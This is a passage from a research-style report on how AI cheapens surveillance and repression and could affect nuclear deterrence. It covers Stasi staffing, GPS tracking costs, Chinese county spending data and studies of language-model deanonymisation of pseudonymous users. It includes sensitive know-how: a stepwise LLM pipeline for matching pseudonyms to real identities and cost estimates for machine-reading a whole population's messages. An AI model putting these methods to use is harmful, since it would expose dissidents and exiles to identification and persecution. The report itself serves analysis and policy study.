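# How AI may change the cost of surveillance and repression, and the stability of nuclear deterrence

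## Basic ideas: repression, deterrence and detection errors

Artificial intelligence (AI) can lower the cost of finding things that people or states are trying to hide. Researchers worry in particular that a government could use it to search its own population for opponents, and that a nuclear-armed state could use it to search for a rival's missiles and submarines or to watch for signs that the rival has launched an attack. Concealment has long given some protection in both cases, because police could not read everybody's letters and navies could not follow every submarine. Both subjects therefore involve the question of what happens when searching becomes cheaper.

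*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda on how institutions can steer the development and use of AI, is an early work that covers both repression and nuclear deterrence. Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford University, listed four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI, the first two being "robust totalitarianism" and war between great powers, possibly nuclear. He asked how far AI and sensors would enable "cheap, extensive, effective surveillance", and he counted "the security of nuclear retaliation" among the strategic conditions that AI could change.

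Dafoe traces the two risks to more than detection. In his account, totalitarianism also rests on autonomous weapons and social manipulation, and the paths to war include shifts in power and escalation too fast for humans to manage. The role of detection in both risks is clearer on 80,000 Hours' podcast page *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, which lists imagery intelligence that reveals most missile-carrying submarines right next to face recognition that leads to universal surveillance among its dangers. Dafoe's undated slides, *Governing the AI Revolution*, likewise list surveillance directly above nuclear stability and mention that AI-aided intelligence could expose nuclear forces to attack.

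Most of the AI discussed in this report is machine learning. Older programs follow if-then rules that a programmer wrote, whereas a machine-learning program derives a rule from examples, so its quality depends heavily on those examples.

- **Image and face recognition.** Image recognition sorts pictures by what they show, and face recognition compares a face with a store of known faces. Feldstein (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression*, describes a Malaysian auxiliary police force that arranged with the Chinese company Yitu to check images from officers' body cameras against a central database. An intelligence analyst can use related software to look for missile launchers in satellite photographs.
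- **Prediction from records.** These programs take data such as travel, calls, purchases or past arrests and produce a score for how likely a person is to do something. Military versions take readings from radar, sonar or infrared sensors and score how likely it is that a submarine or a missile caused them.
- **Language models.** These are the technology behind chatbots, and they process and write text. A security service can use one to sift messages for criticism, a job for which Feldstein already saw governments using simpler algorithms. A military staff can use one to summarise intelligence or to suggest responses in a crisis.

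These programs can rely on data collected by cameras, phones, satellites and underwater microphones, which AI makes cheaper to interpret. *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter by Dafoe (2022), gives the example of software that turns video from a pedestrian square into a record of who was where, when, and doing what. Where no sensor reaches, there is no data to analyze. This limit matters much more under the sea than in a city full of cameras.

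### Surveillance, repression and co-optation

Surveillance means collecting and analysing information about people to identify, track or influence them. *Surveillance* (Lyon, 2022), by the sociologist David Lyon, similarly describes it as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details", with purposes that include protection as well as management and influence. A health service that traces a sick person's contacts is therefore also doing surveillance. Lyon follows the concept from direct observation, through the sorting of people into categories, to digital records and then "dataveillance", the continuous analysis of data that people generate in daily life. The later forms build on the earlier ones and lower the cost of watching each person, because a single query can search a whole population's records, whereas an officer on foot can follow only one suspect at a time.

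Repression is a state's use or threat of sanctions to stop people from opposing it. *The Strategic Use of State Repression and Political Violence* (deMeritt 2016), a survey of the research, includes both institutional and physical force, so a ban or a trial can count as well as a beating. Ordinary policing does not count. Under the criteria deMeritt adopts, state coercion becomes repressive when it violates freedoms such as speech and assembly, breaks due process, or threatens people's physical security.

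Other scholars define repression more broadly. *The digital repression of social movements, protest, and activism*, by Earl, Maher and Pan, includes any action that is meant to raise the costs of activism or that does so in fact. By this definition, surveillance can itself be repression, for instance when people stay away from a march because they expect cameras, and some political scientists do list spying as a form of repression. Keeping the two terms separate is still useful, because whether more surveillance leads to more repression then remains an empirical question.

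Repression can be targeted at identified individuals or applied indiscriminately to whole groups or places. Indiscriminate repression needs less information, but Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, lists foreign sanctions, lower economic output, mass backlash and splits within the ruling elite among its possible consequences. The alternative to both is co-optation, which means winning support or acquiescence with benefits such as public services or jobs.

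In Xu's theory, these choices depend on what the dictator knows. People who fear punishment hide what they think, so the dictator cannot tell committed opponents, who might organise a protest, from moderates, who might join one. The dictator therefore spends on services for everybody. This does not win over the committed opponents, but it keeps many moderates from joining protests, which need both groups. Once surveillance identifies the organisers, arresting them becomes cheaper, and the dictator can cut the general spending. Xu restricts the argument to stable dictatorships without large resource revenues.

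deMeritt reports that repression is cheaper than concessions because every government already has police and soldiers. In Xu's theory, this common assumption holds only if the government knows whom to arrest.

It follows that the cost of watching one person is a poor guide to the cost of keeping control. A simple sum separates them:

*total cost of control = (n × w) + (a × r) + G + L*

Here *n* is the number of people the state watches, and *w* is the cost of watching each of them. *a* is the number of people it takes action against, and *r* is the cost per person of investigators, courts and prisons. *G* is what the state spends on co-optation, and *L* is the loss that repression itself causes, for example through backlash or a weaker economy. AI most directly affects *w*. A government may respond by watching many more people, so *n × w* need not fall. More alarms can also lead to more arrests,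 which raises *a × r*. But more accurately targeted arrests could reduce *L* and allow the government to cut *G*.

Xu compared Chinese counties that had completed the Golden Shield Project, a digital police surveillance system, with counties that had not yet done so. Although the system made surveillance cheaper, it increased local spending on public security. It also reduced the provision of public goods. Whether the total cost of control rose or fell is less clear, because the savings on public goods offset at least some of the extra security spending.

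Repression is difficult partly because a ruler depends on officers and officials who, as deMeritt notes, have some discretion over the orders they receive. They may not do what the ruler wants when the ruler cannot see what they do, which political scientists call a principal-agent problem. *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021), a report from the United States Institute of Peace, argues that digital tools make public life easier for the state to observe and also give nonviolent movements fewer opportunities to win over the loyalists a regime depends on. The second effect could be worth more to a ruler than any saving on cameras and analysts.

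### Deterrence and the basing of nuclear weapons

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from acting by making the action seem too harmful to the adversary itself or too unlikely to succeed. Between nuclear-armed states, the threatened harm is retaliation. A first strike is the nuclear attack that starts an exchange, and a second strike is the attacked state's nuclear response. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons, and of the system for ordering their use, would survive a first strike to inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker.

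In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, called the ability to retaliate the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence. Her co-author Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that although the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, the United States has limited leverage over matters that Russian leaders consider vital, because they can always raise the risk of nuclear war. If AI removed a rival's ability to retaliate, it would also remove this limit.

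Counterforce is an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces, rather than its cities, to prevent or weaken retaliation. In the extreme case, called a "splendid first strike", the attacker destroys the whole arsenal at once. Lalwani described two other ways to undermine retaliation, or a "second strike". An attacker could disable the rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, support leaders' decisions and carry their orders to the forces. It could also build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival managed to launch.

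How much a splendid first strike depends on finding things varies with where the weapons are.

**Silos** are hardened underground shafts for missiles. They do not move, and rivals generally know where they are, so better search gives an attacker little extra help. Their protection comes from concrete, their numbers, and the possibility of launching the missiles before the attacking warheads arrive.

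**Mobile launchers and bombers.** Russia and China put missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases and hide under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. To destroy them, an attacker has to find and track them until its own weapons land. Bombers usually sit at known airfields, so they survive by dispersing or taking off before an attack arrives.

**Submarines.** A missile submarine can stay submerged for months in an enormous area of ocean. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. Most analysts consider them the part of a nuclear arsenal most likely to survive an attack. Britain relies on submarines alone, while the United States also has bombers and missiles in silos, a combination called a triad.

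Cheaper search therefore mainly affects mobile launchers and submarines. For silos and bombers, AI matters more for detecting an attack early, since their survival may depend on getting minutes of warning.

Strategic stability and crisis stability describe whether deterrence keeps the peace. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, defines strategic stability, in essence, as a situation in which potential adversaries feel no pressure to strike first, so war starts only if a state deliberately chooses it. This depends on intentions as well as capabilities. When assessing strategic stability, many analysts also ask whether either side feels driven to build more weapons. Crisis stability is a narrower term. It means that neither side gains by striking first, even when war seems likely.

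The terms overlap in use, and the article includes crises in its general definition. The distinction is still useful because one kind of stability can exist without the other. Two states may remain at peace for years because neither wants a war, yet have forces so exposed that each would do better to shoot first in a serious confrontation. AI could create this situation without any visible change in peacetime if it made one government doubt that its submarines or launchers would survive an attack.

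### False alarms, missed cases and base rates

All of these searches produce errors. A false positive is an alarm raised when there is no real case, and a false negative is a real case that raises no alarm.

| What the state is looking for | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents at home | A harmless person comes under suspicion | An organiser stays unknown |
| A rival's launchers and submarines | A decoy or an ordinary truck becomes a target | A weapon survives and can retaliate |
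| A missile attack | The system reports an attack that is not happening | A real attack arrives without warning |

Detection software usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by Anastasopoulos and Lian, describes the trade-off this creates for a regime looking for challengers. A lower threshold catches more challengers but also flags more innocent people, which provokes backlash, while a higher one misses more real threats. Better software or data can reduce both errors, but moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

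The number that matters to whoever has to act on an alarm is the share of alarms that are real. It depends on three quantities. The base rate, *b*, is how common the thing is before any test. The detection rate, *s*, is the share of real cases that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless cases that raise one. In a group of *N* cases, *N × b* are real, and *N × b × s* of those raise an alarm. The other *N × (1 − b)* are harmless, and *N × (1 − b) × f* of those raise an alarm as well. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms, *N* cancels out:

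*share of alarms that are real = (b × s) ÷ [(b × s) + (1 − b) × f]*

People often confuse *f*, the share of harmless cases that are wrongly flagged, with the share of alarms that are false. The two can differ greatly when the thing sought is rare, because even a small *f* produces many false alarms when most cases are harmless. If one case in a thousand is real, a system that catches every real case must wrongly flag fewer than about one in a thousand harmless cases for most of its alarms to be genuine. If real cases are ten times rarer, *f* must be about ten times lower too. The formula is relevant to both repression and deterrence, because dissidents whom a regime considers dangerous are rare in most populations and nuclear attacks are rarer still.

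The same relation is easier to use in the form of odds:

*real alarms ÷ false alarms = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [s ÷ f]*

The first factor describes the world and the second describes the detector. A second detector multiplies the odds again by its own *s ÷ f*, so a cross-check with a different kind of sensor can be very valuable. This holds only if the two detectors err independently. Two programs trained on the same faulty data may well make the same mistake, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

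States seldom know these quantities well. Citizens hide their opinions, so the base rate of dissent is uncertain, and there have been too few real nuclear attacks to measure how often a warning system would detect one. People trying to avoid detection also adapt, which can change *s* and *f* after a system has been tested.

The consequences of each error also differ. When police arrest the wrong person, that person suffers first, and the regime is harmed only if the anger spreads. When they miss an organiser, they can usually look again the next day. A state that wants to disarm a nuclear rival has no such second chance. Winter-Levy points out that it would have to locate every submarine, mobile launcher and silo at the same moment, since a single surviving submarine could carry enough warheads to deprive the attacker of any meaningful victory. A detector could therefore make repression much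 easier and still be far too unreliable to support a first strike.

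## What it costs to watch a person

The cost of watching one person, *w* in the formula for the total cost of control, has three parts: sensing what the person does, with a camera or an officer on the street corner; recording it; and having a person or a program analyse the record. Sensing and recording became cheap as people began to carry phones and to shop, read and talk through computers. Analysis stayed expensive for longer because people had to do the reading and listening.

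### Watching by hand in East Germany

The Stasi, communist East Germany's secret police, did most of its surveillance by hand, so its staff numbers give a baseline. According to the BStU, the German agency that kept its files, the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees in 1988 and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, who informed on others under aliases. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports the same number of informers for 1989. In a country of 16 million, that was one employee for every 176 inhabitants, and one employee or informer for every 57. At the same ratios, today's China would need about 8 million employees and more than 16 million informers.

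The ratio overstates the labour needed for surveillance alone. Besides opening mail, eavesdropping and secretly entering apartments, the Stasi's staff intimidated dissidents, ran criminal investigations, guarded government buildings and spied abroad.

Even so, the staff was too small to watch everybody closely, although the BStU's website describes all of East German society as under total surveillance. If all 91,015 employees had done nothing but read and listen for eight hours a day, each inhabitant would have received less than three minutes of attention a day. The Stasi had to choose its targets, and it relied on informers to suggest them.

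### The price of following a suspect

Labour also limits how many suspects a police force can follow. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates how much different ways of tracking a person's location would cost American federal agents per hour. Its scenario is based on *United States v. Jones*, a Supreme Court case about police who had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and monitored it for 28 days.

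An FBI agent of average experience cost about $131,000 a year, or $50 per working hour. A suspect can easily notice or lose a single agent, so police surround the suspect with about five, and one can follow whichever way the suspect turns. This cost $250 an hour on foot and $275 an hour with five cars. A GPS tracker took two agents an hour to fit and another hour to remove, and the service fee was about $40 a month. Over 28 days the total was $240, or $0.36 an hour. Phone companies charged the police between $30 a month and $100 a day for a customer's location. The lowest of these prices works out to $0.04 an hour.

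The saving grows with time, because most of the cost of a tracker is the labour of fitting and removing it. Over 28 days, following someone with five cars costs 770 times as much as using a tracker. Over a single day the tracker costs $10 an hour, which probably explains why *The Cost of Surveillance*, a summary on Soltani's website, gives a ratio of only 28.

At the time of the *Jones* ruling, the FBI had 3,000 trackers in use. Bankston and Soltani calculate that following 3,000 people with five agents each would have taken 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 the bureau employed. This is an underestimate because no agent can work around the clock. With the 50-hour week the essay assumes, keeping five agents on a suspect at all times takes about 17 people, or roughly 50,000 for 3,000 suspects.

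Bankston and Soltani used these figures to propose a legal test. High costs used to protect people from long-term tracking even where no law did, because police could afford it only in important cases. Bankston and Soltani argue that this protection is gone if a new technique costs a tenth or less of the old one, and that courts should then treat the technique as a violation of a reasonable expectation of privacy. A radio beeper, which two agents follow in one car, costs about $105 an hour. Following someone with five cars costs less than three times as much, so the beeper passes the test, while GPS tracking fails. Critics could say that the test penalises the police for becoming efficient, but Bankston and Soltani reply that ordinary efficiency gains fall short of a tenfold saving. They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

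The estimates count only the extra cost of each investigation. They leave out equipment and the cost of reviewing the location data once the police have it. Review adds little for one suspect, because a detective can look over a month of car journeys in an afternoon, but it could easily be the largest cost for a government that collects the journeys of a whole city.

### From recording to reading

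Phone tracking is cheap mainly because the phone company already has the information. To receive calls, a mobile phone registers its position with the network several times a minute, so no officer needs to follow its owner. Card payments and messaging apps leave similar records. The owners of these systems pay to run them for their own purposes, and a government can demand the data or, in some countries, buy it.

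Stored records also remove the need to pick a suspect in advance. An officer who has followed the wrong person cannot go back and follow the right one, but an analyst with a database can look up where that person went. In *AI and Mass Spying* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier gives the example of a search for all pairs of phones that moved towards each other, switched off, and came back on an hour later while moving apart. The search might uncover a secret meeting between two people whom nobody had suspected.

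Schneier calls this mass surveillance and distinguishes it from mass spying. A private detective conducting surveillance reports where a person went, whom they met and what they bought, while one who is spying plants a microphone and reports what the person said. Both are surveillance under Lyon's broader definition, but their costs used to be very different. Computers have long been able to sort locations, times and phone numbers, but a person had to listen to conversations. Schneier argues that the shortage of listeners kept spying from becoming a mass activity.

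Keyword searches only partly replaced human readers. A censor's program could block every post containing a forbidden phrase, but people got around it by choosing other words. A language model can respond to meaning, so it can pick out a plan to meet at the square on Sunday even if nobody writes "protest". Schneier's examples include asking who is planning to attend a political protest, and finding a group's leader by looking for someone whose instructions other people pass on. *AI and Spying* (2025), his update of the essay for a law journal, still describes mass spying as about to begin. His essays explain convincingly why the need for human readers limited spying, but they do not measure how well the models do the job.

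*I ran Claude on real leaked search histories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal test of such analysis. It used search logs from some 650,000 users, which the internet company AOL had released in 2006. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the raw logs of five to ten users at a time and summarised each person. From one user's 3,349 searches, it inferred a home region, an approximate age, a religion, a recent operation and marital trouble. Nobody could check these conclusions against the real person, and a commenter objected that a story which makes sense is not necessarily correct. The test therefore shows that detailed profiles have become cheap to produce, but not how often they are right. Researchers can measure that only where they know the truth about the people profiled.

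### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

Researchers do know the right answer in some tests of deanonymisation, which means working out who writes under a pseudonym. Identifying one person used to take a skilled investigator hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do it instead. Most of the team works at ETH Zurich, and one member works at Anthropic.

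The team first collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the team knew who they were. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person from the summary. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and declined to answer for most of the rest. It therefore identified 67% of all targets correctly (its recall), and 90% of the answers it gave were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

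An agent that depends on commercial search engines is hard to study, so the researchers also built a fixed procedure for matching two sets of profiles:

1. A language model extracts personal details from each user's posts, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. A program converts the details into lists of numbers that are similar for similar people, and selects the 100 closest candidates.
3. A cheap model picks the likeliest candidate or abstains, and a more capable model checks that one pair.
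4. The second model states its confidence, and the researchers accept only matches above a chosen threshold.

They tested this procedure on 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, it matched 45.1% of the profiles. An adaptation of an older statistical method matched 0.1%, and using the second step without the third matched only 4.4%, so most of the gain came from models comparing candidates in detail. In a separate test of how the method scales, it matched 33.0% with the same pool and precision. Together, the two results suggest a match rate of between a third and a half under these conditions.

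The method's recall falls slowly as the number of candidates grows. At 90% precision, it fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000, and Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would be about 45% with a million. People who write more are also easier to find. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films in different communities, recall at 90% precision rose from 3% for people whose two profiles had one film in common to 48% for those with ten or more.

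The estimate of how the method would perform when few targets have a match in the pool deserves more caution. Most of the tests assume that every target has one, which a real investigator could not count on. The researchers therefore calculated that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, the method would still identify 9% of those targets, and 90% of its answers would be right. To be that precise, it would have to name a wrong person for fewer than about one in a million of the targets without a match. The researchers had only 5,000 such targets. Even if the method made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could still be as high as about six in 10,000, and then fewer than 2% of its answers would be right.

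The Hacker News users had also chosen to publish their identities, so they were probably less careful than people who are hiding, and the team accepts that its recall may be too high as a result. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, removed the direct identifiers, and asked 15 model set-ups to name the person behind each one. The best five were right 47% to 48% of the time. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, 89% to 97% of the answers the models labelled high-confidence were correct. These people also had public web pages, so people with little information online should be harder to identify.

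Wen and Li's results also suggest that simple defences are unlikely to work. They masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models had identified, and at least one model still identified 85% of them. Instructing the models to protect privacy reduced accuracy much more, from 75% to 22%, but a government would not give that instruction. Two of the five best set-ups used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so a government would not need the cooperation of an American AI company.

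Identifying people in anonymous data also takes less skill than it used to. A well-known earlier attack identified people in a supposedly anonymous set of Netflix ratings, using a matching formula that its inventors had designed for the purpose. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), researchers gave AI agents a few of a person's film ratings, with deliberate errors, and asked them in ordinary language to find the same person among 1,000 anonymous records. The best agents could reproduce the earlier attack.

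A government that controls a website can often skip deanonymisation and order the owner to hand over the user's phone number. Deanonymisation matters more where the government lacks that power, for example when exiles, or citizens using a foreign forum, write under pseudonyms. Security services previously had to reserve their investigators for the most prominent critics, but at a few dollars per name they could investigate every account that criticises the government.

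### Reading ten million people's messages

The cost of reading everything a population writes is easier to estimate. Suppose that ten million people each produce 5,000 tokens of text a day. Tokens are the pieces of words that language models process and that providers charge for, and 5,000 of them are about 3,750 English words. In November 2026, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the small models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all cost $0.10 per million tokens of input. One reading of everybody's text then costs:

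*10,000,000 people × 5,000 tokens × $0.10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $5,000 a day*

A person who reads 250 words a minute needs 15 minutes to read the same 3,750 words. Reading that much for each of ten million people would take 2.5 million hours a day, or 312,500 readers working eight-hour shifts. That is more than the Stasi's employees and informers combined, and East Germany had a larger population. Human readers would be as cheap as the model only if each earned less than two cents a day.

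Providers also charge $0.50 per million tokens for what the model writes, so a 100-token note on each person adds $500 a day. Models that reason at length before they answer write many more tokens. At 2,000 tokens per person, the reasoning would add $10,000 a day, twice the cost of the reading.

Other assumptions change the bill for input as follows.

| Assumption | Tokens per person per day | Price per million tokens | Cost per day |
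|---|---|---|---|
| Small American model | 5,000 | $0.10 | $5,000 |
| Open-weight model, overnight | 5,000 | $0.05 | $2,500 |
| DeepSeek, off-peak | 5,000 | $0.22 | $11,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, a frontier model | 5,000 | $8.00 | $400,000 |
| Every word a person hears, reads or says | 140,000 | $0.10 | $140,000 |

The overnight price comes from Doubleword, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, and the Chinese price comes from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. The last row uses the LessWrong post's rough estimate that a person takes in 105,000 words a day from all sources. Even at that volume, the cost is about $51 million a year for ten million people, or $5 each.

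A government could cut the cost by having a small model read everything and pass only the most suspicious 1% to the frontier model, which could read that share for $4,000 a day. Lermen and colleagues saved money the same way, using a cheap model to choose each candidate and a better one to check it.

The price of using AI models has been falling quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* (October 2025) lists the company's small model at $1 per million input tokens, ten times the price of its successor about a year later. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by roughly 80% in July 2026, to $0.20. By November the next version cost half that. The companies are competing for ordinary business, but some of that work is technically much the same as sorting citizens' messages. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier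 with GPT-5.6* predicts that lower prices can make it economical to analyse documents on a large scale and to classify customers' messages.

Bankston and Soltani left the interception of communications to later work. If their tenfold test applied to interception, replacing human readers with a model would fail the test by a factor of thousands at any normal wage.

The $5,000 excludes most of the cost of a working system, starting with the cost of obtaining the text for a model to read. If messages are strongly encrypted, the messaging company may have nothing readable to hand over. The state can hack individual phones instead, but this is slower and more expensive than copying a company's database. Monitoring spoken conversations also requires microphones and transcription.

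Text costs little to store, but video is expensive. The ten million people's messages in the example take up about 200 gigabytes a day, so a year of them fits on a handful of large hard drives. Fewer than twenty cameras recording continuously at modest quality produce as much data.

The cost of integrating data is harder to estimate. A message is of little use to the police until they can connect the account that sent it to a name, an address and perhaps a face, and different agencies may keep these in separate databases with different formats.

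Someone also has to check the results. If the model flags one person in a thousand, it produces 10,000 names a day. At an hour per name, checking them takes 1,250 officers. Even at $50 a day each, they would cost $62,500 a day, more than twelve times the price of the reading. Many of the alarms will be false, and acting on the real ones takes courts and prisons, which don't get cheaper when tokens do.

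### How a Chinese city joins its systems

*China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) counts 700 million surveillance cameras in China, one for every two citizens. Even if each guard could watch 50 screens at once, monitoring them all live would take 14 million guards per shift, so the cameras would be of limited use without software to analyze the footage.

Weber describes a system with several layers. Cameras, drones and other devices at the edge have enough computing power for a narrow task, such as picking a wanted person's face out of a crowd. Fibre-optic cables and 5G networks carry the results to cloud-computing centres, where a platform known as a "city brain" combines them with other data, such as traffic data, and looks for broader patterns, including signs of unrest. Police officers in a command centre see its output on large screens, decide what to do and send out units.

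The layers let officers combine weak pieces of information. Phone location and a face-recognition camera can together establish who was at an internet café and for how long. Language models also let officers search the video in ordinary words. According to Weber, the newest ones can let police search hundreds of thousands of cameras for a person in a green hoodie, or for a particular car that behaved unusually in the past week. They can also suggest where to send patrols and how many officers an incident needs.

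Hangzhou, a technology centre near Shanghai, could track cars a decade ago. It now also tracks pedestrians, cyclists and the goods that pass through its airports and railway stations.

Many of China's surveillance systems are still not connected. Cities and provinces bought their equipment from different companies, so their systems do not always work together, and even within one city the police often use software that is incompatible with other services' software. Two regions, with about 283 million inhabitants between them, a fifth of China's population, have begun to share data across provincial borders. One is Beijing with its neighbours Tianjin and Hebei, and the other is Shanghai with Jiangsu and Zhejiang. Information from Tibet still passes through layers of officials before it reaches the capital. Those officials can play down bad news, which gives the central leadership a reason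 to want a direct connection.

Much of Weber's article concerns what may come next rather than what already exists. In March 2025 the computer company Lenovo introduced a platform that can carry out decisions as well as recommend them, and chose the cities of Wuyishan and Yichang as the first to use it. Humans there still set the goals and approve crucial decisions. Weber also describes a hypothetical system that would identify everyone at a protest, block them from public transport and assign them daily sessions with an indoctrination program.

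Weber describes the Chinese surveillance state as, for now, costly, corrupt and dependent on a great deal of human effort. He quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei, who credits the Communist Party's control more to its millions of informers, many unpaid, than to cameras or AI. Weber expects machines to take over more of this work, but he agrees with Pei that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door. Police officers still visit dissidents, Tibetans and Uyghurs, and inspect internet cafés to check that owners record customers' identity cards.

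## What repression costs beyond watching

A small model can read ten million people's messages for $5,000 a day, but surveillance is only part of what repression costs. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2020) published part of a *Foreign Affairs* essay arguing that digital tools let despots monitor more people with far fewer resources, because "no one has to pay a software program" to read text messages or track movements.

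The cost of watching covers only finding opponents. The state must also act against them, keep its own agents loyal, and bear the backlash and economic damage that repression causes. In the formula for the total cost of control, the agents' pay is part of both the cost of watching (*n × w*) and the cost of acting against opponents (*a × r*), and a mutiny would add to the loss *L*.

### Arrests in place of benefits

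In Xu's theory, a dictator who arrests organisers can spend less on services meant to placate moderates, which is a reason to expect savings beyond those on surveillance itself. A dictator could also try to buy off the organisers one by one, but Xu argues that this rarely works. People who hate a regime can cost far more to win over than to imprison, and neither side can trust the other, since the dictator can stop paying once the danger has passed and the organiser can take the money and protest anyway. The realistic choice is therefore between arrests and general services, and it depends on how likely the police are to find the right people.

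Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a city of one million people has 100 committed organisers. The government can spend $20 per resident on services, or $20 million, which keeps the moderates at home. Or it can arrest the organisers at $50,000 each for investigation, trial and prison. If the police know exactly who the organisers are, this costs $5 million. If only one suspect in ten is an organiser, the police have to arrest 1,000 people to catch all 100, which costs $50 million and also angers the families of 900 innocent people. The two policies cost the same at 400 arrests, when one suspect in four is an organiser. If surveillance is more accurate than that, arrests are cheaper.

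With perfect information, the government in this example spends $5 million more on security and $20 million less on services. Better surveillance raises its security budget but cuts the total cost of control by $15 million, so a growing security budget is poor evidence that surveillance has failed to save money.

### What Chinese counties spent

Xu tested the theory on about 2,860 Chinese counties, which have some 500,000 residents on average. These counties resemble small dictatorships in that their leaders divide a limited budget between police and public services, and need local stability to advance their careers.

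The first phase of the Golden Shield Project gave local police population databases, a list of people to monitor closely, and terminals that scan identity cards in hotels, internet cafés and stations. In 2006 the Ministry of Public Security gave awards to about 40 prefectures, the administrative level above counties, for completing it. Xu infers that these prefectures had finished by 2005 and that the other 280 had not. The study uses a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in spending after 2005 in counties with a finished system and subtracts the change in the other counties. This removes the effects of nationwide trends and of permanent differences between counties. The result measures the system's effect on spending if spending in both groups would otherwise have risen in parallel.

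The second phase added street cameras. For this phase, Xu compared about 660 pilot counties, where the systems began operating in 2008, 2010 or 2012, with other counties. Data on arrests came from the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body whose database lists 4,531 usable cases of political detention between 2006 and 2017.

| Outcome | System | Difference from counties without it |
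|---|---|---|
| Public security spending | Databases and ID tracking | 11.6% more (28.8 million yuan per county in a separate estimate) |
| Welfare spending | Databases and ID tracking | 30.7 million yuan less per county |
| Agricultural spending | Databases and ID tracking | 9.9 million yuan less per county |
| Education spending | Databases and ID tracking | No clear difference |
| Political detentions | Street cameras | 0.095 more per county per year, against an average of 0.13 |
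| Hospital beds | Street cameras | 2.4% fewer |
| Grain production | Street cameras | 4.7% less |

The negative figures do not mean that welfare shrank. It grew more slowly in counties with the system than in counties without it.

The size of the increase in security spending is uncertain. A model that adjusts for each county's spending in the previous year gives 3.6% instead of 11.6%, and Xu treats the two as lower and upper bounds. Only two years of spending data, 2006 and 2007, are available after the first phase was completed. The 40 prefectures had also won awards for excellent work, and police chiefs who are good at finishing projects may also be good at obtaining money. Xu reduces this problem by reweighting the comparison counties so that their earlier spending follows the same path as spending in the 40 prefectures, which gives an increase of 6.9%.

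The evidence on arrests is stronger, because the pilot counties were spread fairly evenly across China's provinces and earlier arrests do not predict which counties took part. But the increase was small, at 0.095 detentions per county, or about 60 a year across all the pilot counties, although the database surely misses some cases. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

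The fall in farm output is the weakest evidence that public goods were cut, since harvests also depend on weather, prices and how fast a county is urbanising. On the more direct measures, the cameras reduced the number of hospital beds but had no clear effect on welfare centres or pupil numbers.

The counties' cuts in services were about 60% larger than their extra security spending. Xu uses this to argue that they did not make the cuts merely to fund security. It also suggests that county governments saved money overall. But the central government paid for most of the Golden Shield Project, and the counties' security budgets exclude that cost, so the state as a whole may have saved nothing.

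Cheap surveillance can create expensive work. Some Chinese citizens travel to the provincial capital or to Beijing to petition higher officials about local grievances. When a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket, the system automatically notifies the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. The alert costs almost nothing, but stopping the petitioner may take the officers a day. Before the system existed, the police might never have heard about the trip, and so would have spent nothing on stopping it. Later AI systems may save some of this labour, since Chinese police forces that bought them appear to have hired fewer officers.

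Xinjiang, where China has detained a million or more Muslims in camps, is an extreme case. Feldstein reports that its authorities budgeted $27 million for security-related investment projects in 2015 and more than $1 billion in the first quarter of 2017. They built a platform that combines data from cameras, phones, checkpoints and bank records, but they also put police stations every few hundred feet in some districts and staffed them with tens of thousands of agents. Feldstein argues that a comparable system without AI would have cost even more. That is plausible, but he gives no estimate, and the government might not have attempted control on this scale without the technology.

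A government that arrests people before they protest still needs riot police. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to show that preventive repression makes protest less predictable. If the state stops the protests it can foresee, those that still happen are more likely to surprise it, so it needs to keep forces on standby.

### Officers who shirk or rebel

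Sending out more officers also makes the principal-agent problem worse. An official may shirk, for instance by filing a report on a household he never visited. The larger danger is that the security forces could use their weapons and organisation to take power. According to a summary on the page of the Journal of Democracy's *Editor's Note*, the US-Israeli war has turned Iran's Revolutionary Guard from the regime's main tool of coercion into the regime itself.

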